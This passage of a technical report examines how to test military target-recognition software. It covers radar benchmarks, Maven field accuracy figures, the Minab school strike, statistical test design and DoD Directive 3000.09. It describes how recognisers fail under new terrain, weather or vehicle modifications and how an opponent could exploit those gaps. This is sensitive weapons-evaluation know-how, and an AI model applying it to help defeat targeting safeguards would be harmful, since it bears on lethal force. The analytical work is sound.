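It then lists every type for which p(y) is greater than a chosen error rate α. With 99 calibration chips and α = 0.1, a type is listed if at least ten calibration chips fit their own types as badly as the new chip fits that type, or worse. The list contains the right type at least 90% of the time, whatever network produced the scores.

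According to *Multi-Scale Conformal Prediction* (2025), the guarantee requires the calibration images and the new image to be exchangeable, meaning their order doesn't affect the probabilities. Chips drawn at random from one collection meet this condition, but a chip from a new scene doesn't. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) adds that the guarantee holds only on average. With ten equally common types, a system could list the right type every time for nine of them and never for the tenth, and still reach 90%.

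The network in Shaya's scene-change test got 96.8% right on held-back chips from its training scenes, so a list with a 95% guarantee would usually need only one type there. In the new scenes, its top answer was right 22.8% of the time. Unless its scores also became much less decisive, the lists would stay short and miss the right type in most cases. No list could include the correct name for a vehicle of an unknown type.

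Chakravarthy, Ashby and Zelnio (2024), in *Calibrated confidences and prediction sets for open set SAR ATR*, applied prediction sets to radar recognition with unknown targets, using a small amount of measured data for training and calibration. An operator could do something similar with labelled chips from each new area, which would restore the guarantee for known types as long as conditions there stayed the same. But this would not make the network better at recognizing vehicles. If its top answer were right only a quarter of the time, the prediction set might need many types to include the right one 90% of the time.

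## What optical benchmarks and field reports add

Radar supplies its own illumination, so its images look much the same by day and by night. Optical and infrared systems depend on sunlight or the heat of the scene, and both change from hour to hour. The best-known accuracy figures from real operations also come from these systems.

### What changes in optical and infrared images

The sun's position determines the length and direction of a vehicle's shadow in a photograph. At the latitude of Kyiv, the noon sun stands about 63 degrees above the horizon in late June and 16 degrees in late December. A vehicle 2.5 m high therefore casts a noon shadow 1.3 m long in June and 8.7 m long in December, even if the camera is in the same place.

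Season and region also change the background. In summer, leaves hide vehicles that would be visible among bare branches in winter. A dark green truck has little contrast with grass and a lot with fresh snow, but snow on the truck covers the edges that a network may have learned to detect. Soil, crops, roofs and roads differ between countries.

Targets appear in less detail on camera as they get farther away. If each pixel covers 0.1 milliradians, which is 10 cm at 1 km, the side of a tank 7 m long and 2.5 m high fills 1,750 pixels at 1 km but only about 110 at 4 km. A radar's range resolution doesn't get coarser with distance.

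A thermal infrared camera records heat, so a tank with its engine running looks different from the same tank after a night in the cold. Its contrast with the ground can even reverse, because sunlit metal is often warmer than the ground in the afternoon and can be colder on a clear night. If a camera shows 10°C as black and 30°C as white, a hull at 28°C looks bright against grey ground at 20°C. If the hull then cools to 11°C and the ground to 14°C, the hull looks darker than the ground. In between, the two reach the same temperature and the outline nearly vanishes.

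A tester can predict these changes from physics, but not how much accuracy a given network will lose because of them. To measure the loss, the tester could train a network on vehicles filmed at 1 km in the afternoon, then test it on the same vehicles at 4 km in the afternoon and at 1 km before dawn. If distance and time of day changed together, the tester couldn't tell whether distance or temperature had caused the errors.

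### Satellite photographs from later years and other regions

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is a public benchmark of ten datasets in which conditions change between training and test. In one of them, FMoW-WILDS, a network assigns each colour satellite image to one of 62 types of building or land use, such as a shopping mall or a road bridge.

*Suitability Filter* (2025) gives the standard training set as 76,863 images from 2002 to 2013, and *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) gives the main test set as 22,108 images from 2016 to 2018. Both sets cover Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania, and researchers report accuracy in the worst region as well as the average. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) describes a different split that keeps 17 countries out of training, so scores from different papers may not come from the same test.

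Koh and colleagues' example network got 55.3% of test images right in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa, the worst region. An average over all regions would hide most of that gap from someone planning to use the network only in Africa. The network was trained on images from Africa too, so training on images from a region doesn't guarantee good results there.

A shortage of training images probably explains some of the gap, but not all of it. *Accuracy on the Line* notes that Africa has the second-smallest number of training images and is usually the worst region, but Oceania has fewer images and usually does better. Schools and shopping malls also look different from region to region, which is probably another cause. A T72 has much the same hull everywhere, so that part of the loss has no close equivalent for vehicles, although the ground around the tank does change.

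Koh and colleagues deliberately chose datasets in which accuracy dropped a lot, so the benchmark can't show how often a change of place or time greatly reduces accuracy. They also list datasets without a large drop, including one on recognizing objects in driving images from different locations. So the radar finding holds for at least some optical images, but a new location doesn't always cause a large loss of accuracy.

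Later work on FMoW-WILDS has tried to reduce the loss. *Contextual Vision Transformers for Robust Representation Learning* (2023) uses each image's region to help the network interpret it. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* reports that its training method made four versions of CLIP, a network pretrained on captioned pictures, more robust to changes in both place and time. Such gains need checking on the imagery a system will use. Koh and colleagues cite a method that helped with ordinary photographs but consistently worsened results on satellite images.

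Optical and radar studies differ more on whether benchmark scores can rank networks. *Accuracy on the Line* found a strong correlation between accuracy under familiar conditions and accuracy under new ones. This matches the ImageNet result but not the ATRNet-STAR result, where the rankings changed. Even a perfect correlation would only help a buyer choose between networks, and the best one could still be wrong most of the time under new conditions.

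### The Project Maven figures

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video, and later extended it to satellite images. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* distinguishes the programme's recognition models from the Maven Smart System, a software platform that combines their output with many other kinds of data and helps officers plan strikes. Both are now called Maven, but accuracy figures for the recognition models don't describe the whole platform.

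The most quoted figures come from a 2024 Bloomberg article. York (2024), in *NYT*, summarized them for the Kyiv Independent two months later, and Toh and Ayoub (2026) repeated them in *The Business of Military AI*, a report for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. All the versions below give human accuracy as 84%.

| Retold by | What the system identified | Where it scored about 60% | Where it scored 30% or less |
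| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| York | a tank | various types of imagery | snowy conditions |
| Toh and Ayoub | a tank | near-perfect conditions | falling snow |
| Air Force Times | objects | overall | bad weather or poor visibility |

By March 2026, a result about tanks in snow was being reported as a result about objects in any bad weather. The three accounts rely on the same figures, so they don't confirm one another. They also differ on whether 60% is the system's average or close to its best, which leaves its performance on an ordinary day unclear.

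None of the accounts gives the number of images. If the system was tested on 20 tanks in each condition, the standard error of the 30-point drop would be about 15 points, and chance could explain a good part of the drop. With 500 tanks in each, it would be 3 points. It is also unclear whether the soldiers and the system were tested on the same images. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a book on Maven in 2026, told The Wire China that the team struggled to measure accuracy partly because it had no human baseline. The 84% may come from a later comparison, but without details of the test it is weak evidence that soldiers are better by 24 points.

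"Accuracy" is ambiguous too. It can mean the share of tanks the system found or the share of its tank labels that were right. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites a figure of about 80% for people, vehicles and buildings one week into Maven's first combat trials. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Manson's book, reports that more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong. Both could be true of the same software. If a video shows 100 vehicles, and the software marks 80 of them along with 120 rocks and bushes, it has found 80% of the vehicles, but 60% of its marks are wrong.

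Bloomberg's 2024 figures don't include a false-alarm rate. Another review of the book, *Point, click, destroy* (2026), reports that long after its deployment in Ukraine, Maven still made ten incorrect detections per square kilometre. At that rate, a search of 1,000 square kilometres would produce 10,000 false alarms. The rate is 100 times that of the radar system Novak and colleagues tested in 1997, though the imagery, terrain and range of objects differed. The review doesn't give Maven's detection rate at that setting.

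### Newer figures from the Philippines and Ukraine

Manson's book has the best field evidence that a change of surroundings can greatly reduce accuracy. *Point, click, destroy* reports that models' success rate fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people stood in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In The Wire China, Manson puts the accuracy there at 30% or lower and says that the objects were different as well as the background, so the background may not explain the whole drop.

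In Ukraine, she says, the models failed to recognize tanks or objects in snow. They also couldn't tell an intact tank from one whose turret had been blown off, so they were no use for judging whether a strike had worked. Detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. After the Americans gathered more satellite images, including pictures of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv, and had contractors retrain the models, the scores began to recover.

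The recovery after retraining on new data makes this case more informative than a single low score, because retraining would not have helped much if the images had been too poor for any model. In the terms of Ben-David and colleagues' bound, at least part of the failure came from the gap between old and new conditions rather than the difficulty of the new images. But Manson gives no figure for the scores after retraining. If the team tested on more pictures of the same column of tanks, the test would have contained near-copies of the training images, the same weakness that affects MSTAR scores.

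Retraining takes time and a lot of labelled images, perhaps 10,000 for a single algorithm according to *Point, click, destroy*. The work in Ukraine took place during a war in which American forces weren't fighting. Manson argues that they might not have time for retraining in the opening days of a war of their own.

Since 2023, the Pentagon has tried to prepare by collecting images of Chinese ships. Manson reports that a model trained on them recognized a Chinese destroyer in a demonstration for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Yet accuracy at sea remains disappointing, and a drop of spray on the lens can interrupt tracking on a boat with one camera. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that target recognition aboard drones has not been successful either. She attributes this partly to late deliveries, bureaucratic infighting and the difficulty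 of fitting software to many kinds of drone, so it isn't purely a failure of recognition.

Recent evidence in Maven's favour is mostly about speed. CSIS cites a series of exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which about 20 people using the Maven Smart System matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It also says the system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. These are large gains in output, but a count of targets struck doesn't show how many were correctly identified.

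### The school in Minab

One of the targets on that first day, 28 February 2026, was an elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. The strike killed 123 children, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. American planners used Maven in the campaign, and the Air Force Times article that repeats Bloomberg's 60% and 30% figures is about Minab, but neither fact shows that the strike was a recognition failure.

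Press reports instead point chiefly to an outdated targeting database. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and the American database still listed it as a military site. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* reports that satellite images had shown separating walls, a playground and sports markings for years. An analyst noted some of the changes as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database.

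The error was in the written record, and the images apparently showed a school clearly enough for a person to notice. No published account describes a recognition error, in which software would have labelled an image of the school as a military building. A more accurate image classifier could have helped only if someone had run it on recent images of the site and compared the result with the database.

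AI may still have contributed in another way. Hindustan Times, citing Bloomberg, says that some staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir, which makes the platform, replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) notes Bloomberg's report that Maven recommended the school as a target, but a platform could do that by ranking sites from a faulty list. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October, and the findings could still change this account. For now, Minab is evidence about stale data and hurried checking, and doesn't belong in a count of target recognition failures.

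### Drawing conclusions from a selective record

Maven's budget is classified, and according to Kraus the project has been exempt for years from reporters' Freedom of Information Act requests. The public therefore learns about a small and unrepresentative share of results. Suppose that software works acceptably in 950 of 1,000 operations and fails badly in 50, and that the press reports one in five failures but only one in 50 successes. Readers would then see 10 failures and 19 successes, a failure rate of 34% instead of 5%.

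Official publicity has the opposite bias, because demonstrations for generals and videos from contractors show cases that went well. Manson's book also includes some striking successes. In one test, Maven detected a shepherd in less than a second, while an analyst had needed 40 seconds. Neither kind of anecdote can be used to estimate a rate of success or failure.

The sources also overlap, because most of the detailed figures since 2024 reached the public through Bloomberg or Manson's book, and Manson wrote about Maven for Bloomberg before the book. Kraus wonders whether officials sometimes gave her a curated view. The evidence on the Air Force missile test and Russia's striped trucks is even thinner.

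Field reports can show that a problem occurs, even when they can't show how often. In real operations, models trained in one place lost tens of points of accuracy when used in another. Benchmarks independently found losses of that size, using known images and published counts, which makes the field figures more believable. The field reports also make it less likely that the benchmark losses result only from how researchers split their data.

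None of this evidence measures the accuracy of the models now in use. The collapse in Ukraine came early in the war, and contractors have retrained the models since. Manson addresses this gap in her conversation with Bateman, arguing that the public needs concrete examples of where an algorithm is reliable, where it isn't, and when commanders decided not to use it.

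## How to design a test for the conditions of use

A benchmark score applies to the conditions that the benchmark's makers happened to record. To find out how a system will perform under other conditions, a tester has to choose test images based on the planned use.

### Listing the conditions and checking the training data

The tester first lists the operating conditions expected in use, the range of each, and roughly how often each value will occur. Mission plans supply the region, season, radar and flying height, but other conditions are easier to overlook. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) says training data may lack below-freezing weather, and warns that dirt on a sensor or an update to its software can change the images. Dudgeon writes that a radar's calibration can drift during a mission, making vehicles look brighter or darker than in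 their reference images by an unknown factor.

A test has to divide angles and other continuous quantities into ranges, and ranges of equal width aren't always best. Shaya's network lost far more accuracy between 45 and 60 degrees than between 30 and 45, so a test needs narrower ranges at steep angles.

The tester then compares the list with the training data. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) describes a measure for this called combinatorial coverage, the share of possible combinations of values that occur in a dataset. Suppose a system will meet four kinds of ground, three ranges of depression angle and three vehicle states (bare, with added armour, under a net). These make 4 × 3 + 4 × 3 + 3 × 3 = 33 pairs of values. Training data from one kind of ground and two of the angle ranges, with all three vehicle states, contain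 2 + 3 + 6 = 11 of the pairs, so coverage is one third. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) use the same idea to compare two datasets. Here, the comparison would list the 22 pairs that will occur in use but are missing from the training data.

A pair counts as covered if it appears in a single image, which is too low a standard for a neural network. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance* that one occurrence of a combination can expose a fault in ordinary software, whereas a network learns from repetition. Recording how many vehicles and sites the training data include for each combination is therefore more useful than recording only whether the combination appears.

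### Splitting the data by vehicle, site, day and sensor

All images of the same vehicle should go on the same side of the train-test split, and so should all images from the same site, day or sensor. Splitting the images at random puts near-copies of training images in the test set.

Splitting images by two properties at once seems wasteful, because some images fit in neither the training set nor the test set. Suppose a team images 12 vehicles at each of four sites, for 48 combinations of vehicle and site, and holds out three vehicles and one site.

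| | Three training sites | One new site |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nine training vehicles | 27 combinations, for training | 9, to measure the effect of a new site |
| Three new vehicles | 9, to measure the effect of a new vehicle | 3, for the main test |

Only three combinations have both a new vehicle and a new site. The remaining 18 are still useful because they show whether a drop in performance in the main test comes from the vehicle or the site.

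Days and sensors need the same treatment. Images from one day share soil moisture and radar calibration, so a team that visits each site only once can't tell whether a poor result is due to the site or the day. Revisiting even a few sites would help.

A single held-out site may also be unusually easy or hard. *Forward-Facing Near-Infrared Adds Little to Colour for Farm-Machinery Traversability* (2026), a study of using cameras to find drivable ground, deals with this by holding out each of three areas in turn. It also compares the split by area with an ordinary split limited to the same driving environment, so the difference reflects only the change of area. In *A Benchmark for Vehicle Attribute Classification in Cross-Domain Surveillance Scenarios* (2026), two of the test protocols allow no vehicle to appear in both training and test. Another has 94 vehicles in both, and the paper reports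 this number, which lets readers judge the leak.

### Changing one condition, then several

The first test should use new vehicles and places but otherwise match the training conditions as closely as possible. *Sensor Generalization for Adaptive Sensing in Event-based Object Detection* (2026) does this for cameras that record changes in brightness. Its first test set comes from different towns but keeps the sensor settings used in training, which gives a baseline for tests with other settings. A radar tester could then change the depression angle, the season or the vehicle's equipment, one at a time, and measure how far performance drops from the first test.

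Tests that change one condition at a time can miss failures that occur only when two conditions combine. At a depression angle of 60 degrees, layover can make the crown of a tall tree appear on top of a vehicle parked in front of it in the radar image. A test at 60 degrees in an open field wouldn't reveal this, and neither would a test beside trees at 15 degrees.

*M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) measured how often models that answer questions about pictures cope with changes made one at a time but fail when two are combined. It altered each picture in 20 ways, such as blurring it, and each question in 20 ways, such as adding typing errors, then tested all 400 combinations. Two of the models, both from the Qwen family, answered some questions correctly after each change on its own. Between 26% and 29% of those questions failed under at least one combination, although fewer than 0.6% of the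 individual combined tests failed. About 90% of the failures recurred when the tests were repeated, so most were not random. The percentages don't carry over to radar, but they show how a low average failure rate can hide weaknesses spread across many inputs.

### AdaptSAPS, a graded series of missions

AdaptSAPS, the 2003 problem set that Wise and colleagues built from MSTAR data, follows much the same order. It divides clutter chips into four sets. Set A is uniform natural ground. Set B is mostly edges, such as fences and tree lines, but also includes large roofs and car parks. Set C is single natural objects, such as trees and rocks, and Set D is single man-made objects, such as small buildings. The missions also include confusers, which are objects that resemble targets. Eight of the ten missions are listed here.

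| Mission | Targets | Clutter set | Confusers | Targets / confusers / clutter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Benign | standard T72s | A | none | 40 / 0 / 60% |
| 2. Baseline | varied T72s | B | Slicy | 40 / 10 / 50% |
| 4. Target-poor | varied T72s | B | Slicy | 30 / 10 / 60% |
| 5. Hard clutter | varied T72s | D | Slicy | 40 / 10 / 50% |
| 6. Confusers | varied T72s | B | Slicy, truck, bulldozer | 40 / 30 / 30% |
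| 7. Tracked targets | tracked types | B | Slicy | 40 / 10 / 50% |
| 9. Moderate | tracked types | C | Slicy, truck | 40 / 20 / 40% |
| 10. Hard | combat types | D | Slicy, truck, bulldozer | 40 / 30 / 30% |

Missions 4, 5 and 7 each differ from the baseline in one respect, while 9 and 10 combine several changes. If a system does well on mission 2 and badly on mission 5, the developer knows that the clutter caused the poor result.

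In AdaptSAPS, the system starts with only 72 training chips of a single T72 at 17 degrees and 72 of uniform ground. During a mission it receives one chip at a time and outputs whether the chip contains a target, with a probability. It gets the right answer only afterward and can learn from it before the next chip, so each chip is a fair test before it becomes a training example. AdaptSAPS scores each quarter of a mission separately. A system that learns should do better in the last quarter than in the first.

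Wise and colleagues acknowledge most of what AdaptSAPS leaves out. The system works on ready-made chips and only has to separate targets from everything else, without naming the type. The feedback is always correct, although real analysts make mistakes. None of the data is sequestered, and no vehicle has a turned turret or an open hatch.

The test ignores which collection an image came from, and this is more damaging than its designers assumed. All the clutter scenes come from Huntsville, while eight of the 11 T72s stood at Eglin. A system could learn to associate Eglin's grass with a vehicle or Slicy, and use this in any mission with targets from Eglin. Set A is also too small. Training takes 72 of its 120 chips, which leaves 48, but mission 1 needs about 72 more, so some must appear twice.

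### Control experiments

Shaya recommends that papers on radar recognition report background-only and target-only accuracy with every benchmark score, along with the size of the mask. When vehicles are not centred, a third control should show the network only the position of the mask. Shaya also wants papers that test viewing angle to state the gap between the test angle and the nearest training angle, and whether the amount of training data stayed fixed. The first two controls take two extra training runs per setting, which is little work compared with collecting radar images.

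After a proper split by site, accuracy on the background alone should fall close to the guessing rate. If it doesn't, some clue to the vehicle type has leaked across the split. The guessing rate depends on which types are present. ATRNet-STAR has 40 vehicle types, but only 11 appear in its woodland, so a score of 9% there is no better than picking among those 11 at random.

A network that scores poorly on the background alone may still be misled by the background on new ground. Comparing its accuracy on whole chips with its accuracy on the target alone reveals this, as it did in Shaya's scene-change test.

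These controls involve retraining, so they measure what clues the data contain, and a buyer usually can't retrain a finished product. The buyer could instead image the parking spot with the same radar after the vehicle has driven off. If the system still reports the vehicle, it is using the ground. The buyer could also park a different type of vehicle on the same spot. Neither test requires blacking out pixels.

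### Hidden data and full scenes

People other than the developers should hold the final test set, as Ross and Mossing's emphasis on independence implies. The set needs vehicles and sites that don't appear in the development data, because withheld images of the same tank in the same field would be a weak test.

Each run on a hidden test set gives the developers some information about it. Suppose the set is equivalent to 53 independent images and a system's true accuracy is 90%. The standard error of its score is then 4.1 points, and the best of ten equally good versions would score about 6 points too high if their errors were independent. Whoever holds the set can limit what developers learn from it by allowing a fixed number of runs, reporting only whether each condition passed, and retiring the set when the runs are used up.

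At least part of the test should use full scenes, with the prescreener running, so that missed vehicles and false alarms count toward the score. This requires a rule for matching detections to vehicles, such as counting a detection as correct if it is within 3 m of a vehicle. Wise and colleagues scored chips partly to avoid needing such a rule. Dudgeon notes that testers often report false alarms per unit of area or time instead of as a probability, because the number of opportunities for a false alarm in a scene can be hard to count.

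The scenes should be mostly empty of targets but contain tractors, lorries, sheds and wrecks in realistic numbers. Targets don't have to be as rare as in the field, because the tester can measure the detection rate and the false-alarm rate separately, then calculate what share of alarms would be real in use. It matters more that the test area is large. Novak and colleagues recorded only three false alarms in theirs, so the 95% upper bound is about 2.6 times the measured rate. The measured rate implies 14,000 false alarms in a day of drone imagery, but the true number could be as high as 36,000. The bound assumes that false alarms occur independently, but they often cluster in villages.

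### How many vehicles and sites

Identification accuracy is also more uncertain than published results suggest. Kerekes (2008) observed that many studies of target detection in images used only one or two images and reported their results without error bars. Papers that do give error bars usually count every image as independent evidence, but a system that misidentifies one image of a vehicle is more likely to misidentify other images of it, so these error bars are too narrow.

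Let ρ be the correlation between the results on two images of one vehicle. It is 0 if one result is no help in predicting the other, and 1 if the system always gets either all or none of a vehicle's images right. With N images in total and m per vehicle, the number of independent images that would give the same precision is

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The divisor is called the design effect. For 200 images per vehicle and a ρ of 0.3, it is 1 + 199 × 0.3, or about 61. The 3,203 images in MSTAR's standard test would count as about 53 independent images. MSTAR's 14 vehicles average 229 images each, which lowers that count to 46. At 90% accuracy, 53 independent images give a standard error of 4.1 percentage points, while the usual calculation on all 3,203 gives 0.5.

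The value of 0.3 for ρ is an assumption, but a tester can estimate ρ from how much accuracy varies between vehicles. With many images per vehicle, ρ is roughly the variance of the vehicles' accuracies divided by p(1 − p), where p is the average accuracy. If the average is 80% and the standard deviation between vehicles is 22 percentage points, ρ is 0.22² / 0.16, or about 0.3.

Taking more images of the same vehicles soon stops helping, because V vehicles can't count as more than V/ρ independent images, however many are taken. For MSTAR's 14 vehicles, that limit is 47.

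Choosing a better formula for the error bars matters much less than accounting for the design effect. *Confidence intervals for ATR performance metrics* (Ross, 2001) found that conventional formulas could make the intervals 10 to 15% too wide or too narrow. Ignoring a design effect of 61 makes them nearly eight times too narrow.

A requirement often sets a maximum failure rate. If the true rate is f, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for f gives approximately

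f = 3/n

A system with no failures in 60 independent trials has a failure rate below about 5%, with 95% confidence. This limit is 3 divided by the number of trials. With one failure, the 3 becomes 4.7, so showing the same 5% limit would take 95 trials. A perfect score on a test equivalent to 53 independent images would still be consistent with a failure rate of nearly 6%.

The next table combines the two formulas. It gives the number of vehicles needed, with no failures at all and a ρ of 0.3.

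| Images per vehicle | Failure rate below 10% | Below 5% | Below 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30 | 60 | 300 |
| 5 | 14 | 27 | 132 |
| 20 | 11 | 21 | 101 |
| 200 | 10 | 19 | 92 |

Increasing the number of images per vehicle from 20 to 200 reduces the number of vehicles needed in the 5% column by only two. If there are no failures, the tester can't estimate ρ from the results and has to take it from earlier tests.

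If the requirement applies to each vehicle type, these numbers do too. Testing ten types at 5%, with 20 images per vehicle, would take 210 vehicles. MSTAR's public release has 11 T72s and no more than three vehicles of any other type, so even perfect scores on it can't show that a system meets such a requirement.

Sites are even scarcer. Suppose a system passes at a site if it identifies at least 80% of the vehicles there. To show with 95% confidence that it would fail at fewer than 10% of sites, the tester needs about 30 sites without a failure. After only five sites without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 45%, by the exact formula, which is more accurate than 3/n for small numbers. Moving the same vehicles between many sites is usually a better use of money than bringing more vehicles to one. The sites must also be a random sample of the places where the system will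 operate, or the bound applies only to places like those the tester chose.

A sequential test can reduce the number of images needed to compare two systems. *System comparison procedures for automatic target recognition systems* studies such a test. It checks the evidence as results arrive and ends once the difference is clear enough, but correlated images would make the test stop too soon.

### An example matrix

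The results belong in a matrix of conditions. The example below is for an invented recogniser that names eight vehicle types in images from a drone's radar. In each tested cell, the tester used 24 vehicles that weren't in the training data, three of each type, with 20 images of each vehicle. At a ρ of 0.3, these 480 images are equivalent to about 72 independent images. Each cell gives accuracy in percent, with the 95% lower bound in brackets, and passes if that bound is at least 80%.

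| Surroundings | In training data? | New sites | 20–30° | 30–45° | 45–60° |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open grassland | yes | 6 | 96 (92), pass | 93 (88), pass | 85 (78), fail |
| Snow-covered fields | no | 3 | 88 (82), pass | 86 (79), fail | not tested |
| Village | only below 30° | 4 | 71 (62), fail | 74 (65), fail | not tested |
| Edge of a wood | no | 2 | 62 (53), fail | not tested | not tested |
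| Under nets, any ground | no | 0 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

Five of the eight tested cells fail, the worst at 62%, and seven more cells have no result. The average over the tested cells is 82%, which might look like a pass, so a buyer needs to see these other results beside it. Someone who plans to fly mostly over grassland should also weight the cells by expected use.

Two of the failed cells scored above the pass mark, at 85% and 86%, but these scores are too uncertain to count as passes. Testing more vehicles might settle whether they pass. The lowest of the eight scores is probably partly bad luck, so the tester should repeat that cell with new vehicles before relying on the exact number. A cell can also pass by luck. If its true accuracy is exactly 80%, it has about a one in 20 chance of passing by this rule, and among eight such cells the chance of at least one pass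 is 34%.

The bounds also account only for differences between vehicles, and with two to six sites per row, differences between sites could make the true uncertainty much larger. False alarms need a separate matrix. To show that a system meets a limit of one false alarm per 10 square kilometres, testers need to cover at least 30 square kilometres of each kind of ground without a false alarm.

### When there are too many combinations

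Such a matrix is too large to fill in completely. Eight conditions with three values each make 6,561 cells, and at 480 images per cell a full test would take more than 3 million images. In *Automatic target recognition (ATR) evaluation theory*, Pierson and Ross (2000) call the range of possible problems enormous and performance in practice extraordinarily difficult to estimate.

Testing every combination of conditions is impractical, but a tester can estimate the overall failure rate without doing so. If the tester draws vehicles, places and times at random from the expected use, 60 independent trials without a failure support an upper bound of 5% on the failure rate, at about 95% confidence, whether there are 60 possible combinations or 6 million. However, rare combinations barely affect the result. A system could fail every time in a combination that makes up 1% of use and still meet the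 5% limit, and an opponent who discovered this could make that combination common.

A covering array is a more direct way to test rare combinations. It is a short list of tests that includes every pair of values from different conditions at least once. Larger arrays do the same for sets of three or more values. With four conditions of three values each, nine of the 81 possible tests are enough to cover every pair.

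| Test | Ground | Depression angle | Vehicle | Radar unit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | grass | 25° | bare | 1 |
| 2 | grass | 40° | armour | 2 |
| 3 | grass | 55° | net | 3 |
| 4 | snow | 25° | armour | 3 |
| 5 | snow | 40° | net | 1 |
| 6 | snow | 55° | bare | 2 |
| 7 | village | 25° | net | 2 |
| 8 | village | 40° | bare | 3 |
| 9 | village | 55° | armour | 1 |

The more conditions there are, the more tests this saves. *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST, gives an example with ten settings of two values each. Testing every combination of all ten takes 1,024 tests, but 13 tests cover every combination of values for any three settings. The guide reports that in a NASA database application, 67% of failures depended on the value of one setting, and 93% on the values of at most two.

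Those figures come from ordinary software, where a single run can expose a fault. A recogniser needs many vehicles in each of the nine tests, because it may fail on some vehicles and not others. If the recogniser does badly in test 9, the cause could be the village, the steep angle, the armour, the radar or some combination, and the tester has to run more tests to find out. A failure that occurs only when three conditions combine may not show up at all. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) notes this gap and says testers typically add randomly chosen cases.

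Wan and Wang's results also suggest that, when only a few tests are possible, it is better to start with the conditions most likely to cause failures than to treat all pairs alike. With 25 tests per question, covering arrays for pairs found 53 to 57% of the vulnerable questions. Starting with the strongest changes found 65 to 68%, and starting with the combinations that had most often made other models fail found about 80%. A radar tester could start with steep angles, buildings and trees, where earlier networks failed, and use a covering array for the rest.

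Simulation can help the tester decide which cells to fly. The tester first compares simulated and measured accuracy in a few cells. If the two rank those cells in the same order, simulated failures elsewhere are a good guide to where real flights are needed. Simulated passes are less reliable, since simulated images can lack whatever makes targets hard to recognize in real ones.

The remaining option is to restrict use to the cells that passed. For the invented recogniser, that means using it only on grassland below 45 degrees and snow below 30, and sending all other images to an analyst. Software can enforce this using the flight log, a land-cover map and the weather report. But it can't check for changes the opponent has made to a vehicle, such as added armour or a new kind of net, because nobody knows about them before recognising the vehicle. Restricting use therefore can't replace tests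 on modified vehicles.

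## What official rules require before and after deployment

Most of the Department of Defense's testing rules for recognition software are in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, and a 2024 manual on operational testing, which means testing a system under the conditions in which troops will use it. Both call for realistic tests, but neither sets a passing score.

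In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. That deadline passed in early September, but no new version appears to have come out by early December, so the 2023 text apparently still applies.

### Directive 3000.09

The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human action. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, although software may find and identify possible targets. A drone that marks a possible tank and waits for an operator's approval is therefore semi-autonomous.

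The directive requires both kinds to be tested in realistic operational environments against adversaries who adapt and take practicable countermeasures. It also lists decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations as possible causes of failure. Such testing is much closer to real use than a standard radar benchmark, but the directive doesn't specify terrain, seasons or viewing angles, so test planners have to choose them.

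The tests must provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected. Scharre (2023) points out that the directive's earlier version used the stricter word "ensure". The new wording is more realistic, since no test can rule out every failure, but it leaves open how much confidence is sufficient. One official might accept evidence of a failure rate below 5%, while another might insist on 1%, which takes five times as many trials. The directive requires the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but sets none.

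Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, joined by the under secretary for research for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. Semi-autonomous weapons and some supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles are exempt from this review. The deputy secretary can waive the review in an urgent case, but the separate testing requirement still applies.

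The directive doesn't apply to unarmed platforms or to software that isn't part of a weapon. A surveillance drone that labels trucks can therefore fall outside it, even if a commander later orders a strike based on its labels. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. That would make the rules fit the risk better, because a wrong label from a surveillance drone can have the same consequences as one from a weapon.

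### The manual on operational testing

The Department of Defense manual *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) closes part of this gap because it covers AI systems in general. It focuses on supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples, and excludes generative AI until test methods for it mature. It divides a programme's data into four sets.

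| Dataset | Purpose | Relation to the developers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | Teaching the model | Developers use it |
| Validation | Checking learning and tuning settings | Comes from the same population as the training data |
| Test | Assessing the finished model | Developers and testers share it |
| Independent test | Assessing performance in operations | Testers withhold it from developers |

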